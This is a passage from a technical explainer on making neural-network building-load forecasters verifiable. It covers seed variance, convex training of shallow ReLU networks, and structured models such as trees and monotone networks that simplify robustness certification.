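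Pallage and Lesage-Landry, however, tuned on the first year and a half of data and measured performance on the last year. If settings stay good for that long, the utility can do its 52,000 retrainings a year without searching for new settings every week.

### Where training breaks down

Hyperparameters can also cause trouble in training without randomness. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights on 272 random data points. He varied the two learning rates, one for each layer of weights, over a fine grid. Every run had the same data and starting weights, and every step used all the data.

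Some pairs of learning rates made training converge and others made it diverge. The boundary between them was fractal, and zooming in kept revealing new detail over more than ten orders of magnitude. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports fractal dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98 in these experiments, between those of a smooth curve (1) and a filled area (2).

Convex problems can behave much more simply. Take a single weight w with loss (c/2) · w², where c is positive. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηc, so training converges if η is below 2/c and diverges if it is above. Sohl-Dickstein notes that training only the last layer of the network, which amounts to linear regression, also gives no fractal boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds cosine ripples to simple loss functions, and a fractal boundary appears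 once the ripples are strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

Pallage and Lesage-Landry cite the fractal result to explain why neural networks are difficult to tune. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the fractal structure appears only at the boundary between settings that succeed and settings that fail, and an engineer can stay away from that boundary. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the best settings are typically close to it. Jordan's runs on CIFAR-10 partly support this. A learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest accuracy, and doubling it increased the variance of the networks' true accuracy about fivefold. This sensitivity is a good reason to tune the learning rate carefully, but it is not chaotic.

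### How much the seed changes accuracy

Jordan also gives the best evidence that most variation between seeds is harmless. For each of four training lengths, Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed. The networks trained longest averaged 94.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best beat the worst by 1.4 points.

Jordan then split the test images in half to check whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, was just 0.033 points. Changing the seed therefore mostly changed which test images a network happened to get right, and retraining in search of a better seed would have wasted computing.

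Sometimes the seed changes only the speed of training. *Eddeep* (2026) describes a network that corrects distortions in MRI scans. With most of the six seeds, the loss started to fall after 4 to 12 passes through the data, but with one it took 47. Yet the standard deviation of the final validation losses was 0.44% of their mean. A tuning run that used the slow seed and stopped after 30 passes would have rejected a good setting.

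Other training is less stable. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large on a small dataset, its true accuracy varied by 2.08 points between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only its language model's fine-tuning seed produced about twice the variance that the usual error bar for a finite test set allows for.

The seed also matters more when the data change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier with 50 seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies (standard deviation 2.4 points). A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce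 many models that are equally good on familiar data but behave differently on other data. Two of their models for diagnosing eye disease, which differed only in a seed, had similarly reliable confidence scores on images from four types of camera, but not on images from a fifth type that was missing from the training data.

Jordan's results agree with this. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, true accuracy varied about seven times as much on sketches of the objects as on ordinary photographs. An ice storm or a new tenant would be the comparable case for a building forecaster, and a validation score from normal weeks wouldn't show which seed would give the best forecasts then.

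Even on familiar data, individual predictions can vary between training runs while average accuracy stays stable. Of Jordan's 60,000 fully trained networks, only 36% classified one test image correctly. Average accuracy doesn't show this variation, but a specification may concern exactly that input.

### Verification results vary much more

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much verification results depend on the seed. They trained ten small classifiers of handwritten digits with different seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, allowing five minutes per image to prove that no pixel change of a given size would alter the predicted class. They did the same for ten networks that detect frost in images of Mars, stopping training at 84%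 accuracy.

| Task | Pixel change | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average share of images proved robust | Standard deviation of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 0.06 points | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 0.06 points | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 0.06 points | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 to 0.0008 | 0.20 points | 77.3% to 48.4% | 4.9 to 6.3 points |
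| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 0.20 points | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

Networks with almost identical accuracy differed by up to 83 percentage points in the share of images proved robust. The verifier's random choices are unlikely to be the cause, because *SoundnessBench* (2024) reran α,β-CROWN with different seeds on one test network and got the same outcome every time.

The result is real but easy to overstate, because the average score for digits fell by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the pixel change. Two networks that start to fail at slightly different pixel changes can therefore score very differently at 0.007, although a difference of 0.001 might not matter in use. Seeds would matter much less to a utility whose tolerance is far from the level where its models start to fail. Timeouts also lower a network's score here, so some of the low scorers may only be slower to check.

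Le and Cao repeated Jordan's test with two halves of 50 images. For digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 96.6%, so some seeds really produced more robust networks. For Mars frost, it fell as low as 31.1%. With only 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, which would account for much of the spread in the Mars results except at the largest pixel change.

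Convex training may not be the only way to make verification results stable. Mao and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six certified training methods and tested them against far larger pixel changes. Certified accuracy ranged only from 98.2% to 98.5% for a change of 0.1, and from 93.6% to 94.0% for a change of 0.3. This comparison was between tuned methods, not seeds, but six separately trained networks would be unlikely to score so similarly if the seed alone moved the result by tens of points. Certified training also starts from random weights, so any such stability would have to come from the training objective.

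### What random training costs in certification

A proof applies to one fixed set of weights, so if a verifier proves that a forecaster's worst-case output change L_δ stays below the tolerance, the bound holds whether those weights came from a convex solver or from a training run with a lucky random seed.

Le and Cao object to training several networks and keeping the one with the most proofs, because this treats the seed as a hyperparameter and tunes it after verification. They are right about certified accuracy, which is estimated from a sample of inputs, so the best of several scores tends to be too high. But the objection doesn't apply to a proof that a network meets its specification for every permitted input, which stays valid however many failed networks the engineer discarded. The engineer still needs fresh data to estimate the chosen network's test error if the test set influenced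 the choice.

Randomness can help produce a model that meets the specification. If half of all runs do, five runs will produce at least one acceptable network 97% of the time. A deterministic program that returns a failing model will return the same model when rerun, so the engineer has to change the data or the hyperparameters.

Random seeds and hyperparameter tuning matter partly because they make training harder to reproduce, and reproducibility can be a formal requirement. Saved weights are enough to repeat a forecast, but not to show that the stated data and settings produced those weights. If the training problem is convex, an investigator can check this by solving it again and comparing the results.

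Retraining also adds verification work. New weights need a new proof, so the utility must run 52,000 verifications a year. Convex training doesn't reduce that number, because new data move the optimum too, but it can make the outcome more predictable. If 1% of retrained models fail verification, engineers must handle ten buildings every week. They can retrain with another seed or keep last week's model, whose proof still holds even if its accuracy has slipped.

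Part of an old proof may also be reusable. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) verifies an updated network by starting from the splits that worked for its predecessor. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) instead verifies a network whose weights are intervals. The result also holds for any later network whose weights stay inside those intervals, but wider intervals give looser bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything.

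Both methods work best when the weights change little. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) states that after a large change, many earlier results no longer apply. Training from new random weights is close to the worst case, since even two networks that compute the same function can have their neurons in a different order. Starting from last week's weights should keep the change smaller. A convex problem with a single, stable optimum should also keep it smaller, since only one of the twelve weeks of data is new. For a small forecaster with eight inputs, though, a fresh check may be so quick that these methods save little time.

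## Training that is convex in the weights

A convex training problem can determine the trained network more precisely than a random search does, but training a ReLU network is normally far from convex. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, showed that the training problem for a network with one hidden ReLU layer nevertheless has an equivalent convex form. Pallage and Lesage-Landry build their forecaster on this form.

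### From neurons to linear functions

Start with an ordinary network of m hidden neurons:

f(x) = Σ α_k · max(0, u_k · x), summed over the neurons k = 1, …, m

The vector u_k holds neuron k's hidden weights, one per input, and α_k is its output weight. An extra input that always equals 1 gives each neuron a constant term. Training minimises the loss plus a penalty called weight decay, (β/2) · Σ (‖u_k‖² + α_k²), which keeps the weights small.

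The ReLU and the multiplication of α_k by u_k make this problem non-convex. Pilanci and Ergen's proof uses duality theory, but the result is easier to follow as a series of substitutions.

The first substitution removes the ReLU. Any choice of u switches a neuron on for some of the N training hours and off for the rest. Its activation pattern is the list of these states, with d_j = 1 if the neuron is on in hour j and d_j = 0 if it is off. If the engineer fixes the pattern in advance, the neuron's output in hour j is d_j · (u · x_j), which is linear in u. The weights must really produce that pattern, which takes one linear constraint per hour:

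u · x_j ≥ 0 if d_j = 1
u · x_j ≤ 0 if d_j = 0

The vectors that satisfy these constraints form a cone, meaning that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another.

The second substitution removes the product by replacing each pair of weights, α and u, with a single vector. If α is positive, the neuron computes max(0, v · x) with v = αu. If α is negative, it computes −max(0, w · x) with w = |α|u. In the earlier two-weight example, the perfect solutions (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2) had a ridge of higher error between them. Both have a product of 1, so they become the same solution in the new form and the ridge disappears.

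The penalty changes too. Many pairs u and α give the same v, and the one with the smallest weight decay has ‖u‖ = |α| and a penalty of exactly β‖v‖. The full program lists all P possible patterns and gives each pattern i its own v_i and w_i:

minimise the loss between y_j and Σ d_ji · (v_i − w_i) · x_j, plus β · Σ (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)
subject to v_i and w_i satisfying the sign constraints of pattern i

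Here d_ji is the state of pattern i in hour j. One v and one w per pattern are enough, because the solver can add together two neurons with the same pattern and output sign without changing any training prediction or raising the penalty. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so a standard solver finds the global minimum. The penalty tends to set most of the vectors to exactly zero. Each remaining vector becomes one neuron of an ordinary network:

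u = v_i / √‖v_i‖ and α = √‖v_i‖
u = w_i / √‖w_i‖ and α = −√‖w_i‖

### When the two problems are equivalent

Pilanci and Ergen proved that the convex program and the original problem have the same minimum if the network is wide enough. The required width m* is the number of non-zero vectors in the convex program's solution, and it never has to exceed N + 1. Twelve weeks of hourly data give N = 2,016, so 2,017 neurons are always enough. The result holds for any convex loss, including the absolute error.

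The program must also contain the right patterns. Listing all of them is sufficient, but Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that the patterns of one optimal network are enough. A much smaller program can therefore be exact, but engineers can't use this condition to build one because nobody knows those patterns before training.

Even with this equivalence, training can have more than one optimal solution. For example, splitting one neuron into two that point in the same direction leaves the predictions and the penalty unchanged. Two solvers may therefore return different weights with the same objective value, so an investigator who repeats the training should compare objective values and predictions as well as weights.

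### Counting the patterns

With two inputs, the possible patterns are easy to count. As the vector u turns through a full circle, each training point switches on once and off once. Three points in general position therefore allow six patterns, out of eight conceivable lists of three zeros and ones. For N points and r inputs, none of which is a linear combination of the others, the limit is:

P ≤ 2 · (C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, r−1))

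With 2,016 hourly samples, a neuron with two inputs has at most 4,032 activation patterns, each recording the hours that switch it on. Three inputs allow about 4 million patterns. The building forecaster's eight inputs allow about 5.3 × 10¹⁹, and the extra constant input raises this to about 1.3 × 10²². These patterns are different from the linear pieces of a trained network, which depend on which neurons a given set of input values switches on.

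Each pattern adds 16 variables and 4,032 sign constraints, so the exact program for one building would have almost 10²¹ variables even without the constant input. Pilanci and Ergen's bound on the solving time is polynomial in N for a fixed number of inputs, but exponential in that number. The bound comes to about 10⁶³ operations for this forecaster, ignoring constant factors. They note that no method can avoid the exponential growth in general unless P = NP.

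In practice, engineers sample the patterns by drawing a random vector s, recording the hours in which s · x_j ≥ 0, and repeating until they have enough distinct patterns. Pallage and Lesage-Landry used a tuning program to set the maximum number of neurons for each building, between 10 and 70. Seventy patterns give an optimization problem with 1,120 variables, which is easy to solve, but they are only about one in 10¹⁸ of the possible patterns.

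### What sampling costs

With sampled patterns, the solver still finds a global minimum, but only among networks whose neurons follow those patterns. Leaving patterns out may raise that minimum and can never lower it. Sampling also makes training random again. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, point out that the algorithm is "no longer deterministic". Saving the random seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't improve the result if the sampled patterns were poor.

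Bai and colleagues also proved that once the program has enough random patterns, adding one more is unlikely to lower the training objective. The number needed grows in proportion to N. For 2,016 samples, their formula requires about 81,000 patterns to give 95% confidence that another one has at most a 5% chance of helping. The building forecaster uses less than a thousandth of that number. The theorem doesn't directly limit the distance to the exact minimum, because adding many patterns together might help a great deal even if adding just one rarely does.

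Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, did bound that distance. If the inputs are independent Gaussian random numbers and the number of inputs is large and grows in proportion to the number of samples, then with high probability:

exact minimum ≤ sampled minimum ≤ C · √(log 2N) · exact minimum

The theorem's summary doesn't specify the constant C. For 2,016 samples the square root is about 2.9, so the guarantee permits a training objective at least 2.9 times the minimum. With a failure probability of 5%, the formula for the number of patterns gives about 480,000. The eight weather and calendar inputs don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the guarantee doesn't apply here.

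The theorem is a theoretical advance because earlier exact methods needed exponentially many patterns. But it is weak support for choosing convex training over ordinary training, because Kim and Pilanci proved a bound of the same form for gradient methods that start from random weights, provided less than half of the neurons' activation patterns change during training.

Experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. With 300 samples and 10 inputs, Kim and Pilanci found that about 30 neurons optimised the objective well, although the exact program would have had around 6 × 10¹⁴ variables. Mishkin and colleagues drew 10, 100 or 1,000 patterns for a tumour dataset, ten times each. Test accuracy stayed stable across penalty strengths even with few patterns.

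The same paper also compares convex training with Adam, a widely used gradient method, on 20 small classification datasets. The convex ReLU network had higher median test accuracy on seven datasets, the same accuracy on four and lower accuracy on nine. Its largest loss was on a dataset of car evaluations, where it reached 87.8% and Adam reached 94.8%. Its largest gain was on heart-rate recordings of unborn babies, where it reached 89.9% and Adam reached only 36.5%. Convex training therefore seems to protect against occasional failures more than it raises accuracy.

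In another experiment, they labelled random data with a network of 100 ReLU neurons, so that a perfect fit was possible. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual small-step training on random batches, got stuck at a worse solution in four of ten runs, while every convex run classified all the training data correctly. But the convex program contained every pattern that SGD had produced along the way as well as 100 random patterns, so the result doesn't show that random patterns alone are enough. Neither does a similar experiment by Pilanci and Ergen on a small set of photographs, in which the best of their three approximate programs used patterns from a network already trained with SGD.

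Convexity also matters less for wide networks. Pilanci and Ergen ran SGD from ten random starts on a toy dataset of five points, for networks with 8, 15 and 50 neurons. SGD got stuck in local minima when there were few neurons, and more runs succeeded as the width increased.

### Larger and deeper networks

The sign constraints are the main obstacle to solving larger programs. Mishkin and colleagues therefore also studied a version without them, the gated ReLU network, in which the sampled vector s alone determines whether a neuron is on. Training this network is an unconstrained convex problem that can be solved on a graphics processor. Their solver reached an acceptable solution for half of 438 test problems about a hundred times faster than Adam or SGD. The commercial solver MOSEK often ran out of memory, even with 32 GB.

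This version handled 10-class image datasets. On CIFAR-10 photographs it reached 56.4% accuracy, while gradient methods training the same kind of network reached 50.1% to 54.3%. Better optimisation gained a few points, but a single layer of this kind was still far behind the deep networks that Jordan trained on CIFAR-10, which averaged 94.4%.

For networks that keep the constraints, Bai and colleagues developed an algorithm whose work per step grows with the square of the number of samples, while standard solvers need cubic time. Pallage and Lesage-Landry have no GPU version yet, and they needed fewer than 300 neurons and 3,000 samples.

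Convex reformulations also exist for deeper networks. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) lists analyses of deep ReLU networks and transformers. An exact reformulation may still be impractical for training, because the convex program can again be exponentially large. Bai and colleagues suggest training a deep network one layer at a time, with each layer reducing the error left by the previous ones. Each step could then be convex, but solving every step exactly wouldn't guarantee the best network overall.

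### Verification still needs yes-or-no variables

Mapping the solution back gives an ordinary piecewise linear ReLU network. Like the earlier network with output weights 1 and −2, it generally isn't convex in its inputs, because neurons with negative output weights subtract convex functions. It is guaranteed to be convex in its inputs only if every w_i is zero.

A verifier therefore needs a binary variable and the same four constraints for each unstable neuron, however the engineer trained the network. Convex training may still help indirectly if its penalty removes many neurons, but weight decay can also remove neurons in ordinary training.

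The convex form does offer one simple guarantee. The output of a single neuron can't change faster than |α| · ‖u‖, which equals ‖v‖ or ‖w‖, so the Lipschitz constant of the mapped-back network is at most:

Σ (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

An engineer can require this sum to stay below a chosen K. This constraint is convex, and the mapped-back network then satisfies the limit for all inputs, without any search by a verifier. Ordinary training can impose a similar limit, but it can't guarantee finding the most accurate network that satisfies it.

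The bound can be very loose because it ignores neurons that cancel each other. For the network with output weights 1 and −2, the bound is 3 if the engineer counts only the weights on the input, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. A K low enough to prove a tight tolerance might therefore exclude accurate models that a full verifier would pass.

### Two ways to make a prediction

The engineer can also skip the mapping and predict with the variables of the convex program directly:

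f(x) = Σ (v_i − w_i) · x, summed over the patterns i for which s_i · x ≥ 0

In this gated form, the vector s_i acts as a gate that switches the pattern's linear function on or off. Pallage and Lesage-Landry consider this form sufficient for accurate predictions, and it is the one they verify. Their program for the worst-case output change L_δ uses one yes-or-no variable per gate for each of the two inputs it compares, plus a single variable for the sign of the difference, so 70 gates require 141 variables.

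Pallage and Lesage-Landry state that, if the conditions for equivalence hold, the gated and ReLU forms also agree on inputs outside the training data. A small example derived from the two formulas contradicts this, but it is not a published finding.

Take two training points, (1, 1) with y = 2 and (−1, −1) with y = 0. Let the gate be s = (1, 0), with v = (1, 1) and w = (0, 0). The gate is on at the first point, where v · x = 2, and off at the second, where v · x = −2. The sign constraints hold and both predictions are exactly right, so with no penalty this is an optimal solution. The two forms agree on the training data, but they can differ elsewhere:

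| Unseen input | s · x | v · x | Gated output | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.01, −5) | −0.01 | −5.01 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.01, −5) | 0.01 | −4.99 | −4.99 | 0 |

A change of 0.02 in one input moves the gated output by 4.99, while the ReLU output stays at 0. The jump approaches 5 as the two inputs close in on the boundary, so the gated model has no finite Lipschitz constant. The ReLU switches off where v · x reaches zero, so its output is continuous. The gate switches where s · x reaches zero, and the sign constraints make the signs of s · x and v · x agree only at the training points.

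With such a jump, a tiny change in the measured temperature could move the forecaster's prediction by many kilowatt-hours. A jump at one gate is at most ‖v_i − w_i‖ · ‖x‖, so a stronger penalty on the weights limits the size of the jumps but doesn't remove them. Mapping back to the ReLU form removes them and takes almost no computation. The engineer should then measure the validation error again, because predictions on new data may change.

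The proof must also apply to the form the utility deploys. A large L_δ for the gated form may come from a jump that the ReLU form doesn't have, and a small L_δ for one form proves nothing about the other.

The gates stay fixed during training, so a utility that keeps the same gates every week also keeps the same boundaries between the linear pieces. Only the linear function on each piece changes, so the utility may be able to reuse parts of last week's verification.

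### Starting from a trained network

In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) later warned that convex programs with randomly sampled activation patterns can perform much worse than SGD. To address this, they first train a network in the ordinary way, then read off its activation patterns and improve the network with a convex program.

Earlier work also took patterns from trained networks, but gave each one both a v and a w. A network with 100 neurons then became a program for 200, so any improvement might have come from the extra neurons. Yin and Lesage-Landry instead give a pattern only a v if its neuron had a positive output weight, and only a w if it had a negative one. The size stays the same, and the starting network is one of the program's possible solutions, so the solution found can't have a higher training objective than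 the starting network.

They apply the same idea to a second objective, which penalises an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant instead of the size of its weights. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, but a semidefinite program, which is convex, gives a bound. Including that bound in training creates products of unknowns, so the algorithm alternates between two convex problems. It first holds the network fixed and tightens the bound, then holds the bound's auxiliary variables and the output weights fixed and improves the hidden weights. Each round lowers the objective or leaves it unchanged.

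Yin and Lesage-Landry tested networks with 100 hidden neurons on four real regression datasets and one synthetic function, Rastrigin, with ten trials each. For the weight-decay objective they started from networks trained with SGD. For the Lipschitz objective they started from an earlier method, ADMM, which splits the problem into parts but has no guarantee of converging here. They also tried a sampled version with only 50 of the starting network's 100 patterns, each with both a v and a w. The table gives the average change in the training objective compared with the starting networks, so negative numbers are improvements:

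| Dataset | Weight decay, all 100 patterns | Weight decay, 50 patterns | Lipschitz penalty, all 100 patterns | Lipschitz penalty, 50 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | −23.7% | −14.0% | −5.9% | +27.2% |
| Machine | −9.7% | −5.6% | −7.5% | +10.3% |
| Solar | −3.8% | +3.2% | −3.7% | +4.0% |
| Rastrigin | −3.9% | +13.1% | −3.9% | +109.5% |
| Wine | −1.6% | +75.6% | −5.6% | +101.8% |

With all the patterns, the objective fell on every dataset, as the theory guarantees. With half of them, the convex program beat SGD on only two of five datasets and never beat ADMM. On the wine data, the solver found the convex program's global minimum, but the weight-decay objective was still about three quarters higher than SGD's, so global optimality helps little if the patterns are poor.

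This doesn't directly test the sampling that Pallage and Lesage-Landry use, because the 50 patterns came from a trained network instead of fresh random vectors. The table also compares training objectives, which don't measure how well a model predicts new data.

In a separate test, Yin and Lesage-Landry measured the error on new inputs, both without any attack and under attacks with two sizes of input change. In eight combinations of dataset and starting method, only the network improved with the Lipschitz penalty had the lowest median error across all attack sizes. This is good evidence, though not proof, of better robustness on those datasets.

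The approach gives up part of what made convex training attractive for certification. The starting network needs random weights, a learning rate and the other settings of ordinary training, and the final network has the same patterns as the starting one. A utility could reduce this dependence by starting each week from last week's network. By the same objective, the solver would then return a network at least as good as last week's on the new training data, and only the first network for each building would need a random start. But the patterns might slowly become outdated, so the utility would still have to compare the result with a freshly trained network from time to time.

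## Models whose structure makes the check easy

Restricting how the prediction depends on the inputs can shorten the verifier's search over inputs, and sometimes replace it with a single formula, whereas convex training hardly changes that search. The gain from such a restriction depends on the specification, because a structure that makes output limits easy to prove may not help with the worst-case output change L_δ.

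### Linear and additive models

A linear model predicts f(x) = w · x + b. An input change e moves the prediction by w · e from any starting point, so:

L_δ = δ · ‖w‖_*

The dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of w · e over all changes e of size 1, so its formula depends on how the engineer measures size. For example, let w = (3, −2, 0.5) and δ = 0.1. If every input may change by up to 0.1, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, 5.5, and the prediction can move by up to 0.55. If the absolute changes may total at most 0.1, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, 3, and the prediction can move by up to 0.3. If size is ordinary Euclidean distance, the prediction can move by up to about 0.36.

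Output limits are just as easy to compute. *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025), a paper on learned control models, gives the rule for a box of inputs. The upper limit is the output at the box's centre plus the sum of each absolute weight times half the box's width in that direction, and the lower limit is the centre output minus the same sum. For a forecaster with eight inputs, this sum takes eight multiplications.

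An additive model replaces each term w_i · x_i with a curve f_i(x_i) of any shape. Its highest output over a box is the sum of the eight curves' highest points within the box, so each input can be searched separately instead of searching all eight together. The same holds for L_δ if each input may change by up to δ independently. But the inputs can't interact, so a cold morning must add the same load on a Sunday as on a Monday.

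### One tree is easy, a hundred are not

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the temperature is below −10 °C, and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and the highest and lowest leaf values are the highest and lowest possible forecasts. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the check for local robustness. The verifier computes the smallest input change that reaches each leaf, then checks the predictions of the leaves within range. The work grows with the number of nodes times the number of inputs, so a tree with 127 nodes and eight inputs takes about a thousand steps.

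Computing L_δ means comparing every pair of leaves, about 2,000 pairs for that tree. The result may be disappointingly large, because a tree's prediction jumps at each threshold. If two neighbouring leaves differ by 40 kWh, L_δ is at least 40 kWh for any δ above zero.

Accurate tree models usually combine many trees, which makes the check NP-complete. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that an ensemble still divides the inputs into finitely many boxes, but the number can be enormous. For example, nine thresholds on each of eight inputs give 100 million boxes.

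Checking the trees separately doesn't work either. Calzavara and colleagues give an example in which three trees vote on an input whose value is 11, and an attacker can change that value by up to 2. One tree changes its vote at 10 and another at 12, so the attacker can fool either of them. But no single change fools both, so the majority vote is safe.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) timed exact checks on random forests with 5 to 125 trees of depth 3 to 9. The time grew exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made the checks between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

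Calzavara and colleagues avoid this growth by restricting the ensemble. In their "large-spread" ensembles, different trees' thresholds on the same input feature must be more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change the attacker can make. Changing a feature can then affect the prediction of at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never conflict. The verifier finds the smallest change that fools each tree, sorts these changes by size, and checks whether the attacker can fool a majority of the trees with a combined change of at most k.

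Their training program starts from an ordinary random forest, selects trees and shifts thresholds until the condition holds. On pictures of the digits 2 and 6, verifying a large-spread ensemble of 101 trees took 129 seconds for the whole test set. A standard verifier spent 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and still gave no answer for 190 images. The table shows what the restriction did to accuracy and robustness at the largest input change tested on each dataset:

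| Dataset | Inputs | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary forest | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| T-shirts and dresses | 784 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | 630 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 254 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Robustness on the digits improved greatly with no loss of accuracy. On web spam, accuracy fell by nine points and robustness rose by only one.

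The restriction would probably be harder for a building forecaster to satisfy, because the forecaster has only eight inputs to place thresholds on. If temperature runs from −35 to 40 °C and k is 1 °C, at most 38 trees can use temperature. Calzavara and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with many inputs.

Forecasting also requires boosted trees, which add up numerical scores instead of voting. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to these. If every input may move by up to k independently, the attacker can push each tree to its worst reachable leaf, and the verifier adds up the results in polynomial time. If there is instead a limit on the total change across inputs, the attacker must choose between small changes with little effect and larger ones with more, and the problem is NP-hard again.

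A shared budget for input changes can make even very simple models hard to check. Earlier work extended the NP-hardness result to ensembles of trees with one split each. Each tree uses only one input, so the ensemble is an additive model and would be easy to check if each input had its own independent limit. How an engineer measures input changes can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

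### Monotone models

A model is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the prediction. *BernBRS* (2026) states that, for a single input, if the model is also continuous, its outputs over an interval are exactly the values from the output at the lower end to the output at the upper end. If the model is monotone in all of its inputs, its lowest output over a box is at the corner where every input is lowest, and its highest is at the opposite corner. Two predictions are therefore enough to find these limits, however many inputs the model has. Two more are enough to check local robustness around a chosen point when each input may change by up to δ.

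*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses monotonicity to check networks of connected subsystems, such as road traffic. The method divides each subsystem's range into boxes and evaluates the subsystem only at their corners. This replaces the dense grids and Lipschitz constants that earlier data-driven methods needed for a guarantee.

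Monotonicity gives no such shortcut for L_δ. The verifier must find where the prediction rises fastest, and a monotone function can be flat almost everywhere and steep in one small region. Dividing the input space into boxes gives an upper bound, but with eight inputs, splitting each into ten intervals produces 100 million boxes.

The engineer must also know that the model is monotone. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking this for a trained ReLU network is co-NP-complete, as hard as checking output limits. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) performs the check by searching for an input where monotonicity fails. Engineers can instead build the network so that it is always monotone, which Wurm considers a reasonable response to the hardness result. Regulators sometimes require monotonicity for its own sake. In credit scoring,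 for example, a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

The oldest construction keeps every weight non-negative and uses an activation that never decreases. With the ReLU, however, this also makes the network convex, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) points out, so it can't fit a curve that rises and then levels off. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) removes this limit. It proves that ReLU networks with at least four layers and only non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function. A small case shows why negative weights help:

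f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x))

This function is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays at 1. The two minus signs cancel, so the function never falls, but it is neither convex nor concave. The paper also reports accuracy comparable to that of the best existing monotone networks.

A building's consumption rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning, and it goes up and down over the day, so it isn't monotone in temperature or time of day. Partial monotonicity still helps. If the forecast is monotone in three of its eight inputs, the verifier can fix those three at their limits and search over the other five.

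### Models convex in the inputs

When a forecast is convex in its inputs, a solver can easily find its lowest value over a box. The highest value is always at a corner, because a convex function on a line segment is highest at one of the ends. But a box with d inputs has 2^d corners, and any of them could be the highest. Checking them all takes 256 predictions for eight inputs, which take a fraction of a second, but about 10²³⁶ for a small image with 784 pixels. Branch and bound can skip many corners, though no known method is fast in every case.

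The shape of the permitted set matters here too. If the changes to all inputs can total at most δ, the set has only 2d corners, which is 16 for the forecaster and 1,568 for the image.

Checking the corners is also enough to verify local robustness around an input c. If moving by e lowers a convex function by some amount, moving by −e must raise it by at least as much. The largest drop therefore can't exceed the largest rise, so the verifier only has to find the largest rise. L_δ again needs a longer search because it compares two predictions, and the difference between two convex functions may not be convex.

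If the training program for Pallage and Lesage-Landry's shallow convex network sets every w to zero, the network has this structure when mapped back to ReLU form, because no neurons have negative output weights. The forecast is then a sum of ReLUs, so it cannot be negative on the training samples or on new data. The training problem remains convex under this restriction.

The forecast would be less accurate, because a convex forecast can't rise in the morning and fall in the evening. An engineer could get around this by giving each hour and each day of the week its own input, equal to 0 or 1. The verifier would then check each of the 168 combinations of hour and day at the 64 corners of the box formed by the other six inputs' ranges, or 10,752 predictions in all. This design follows from the formulas but would need testing on real buildings.

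### A certificate from one gradient

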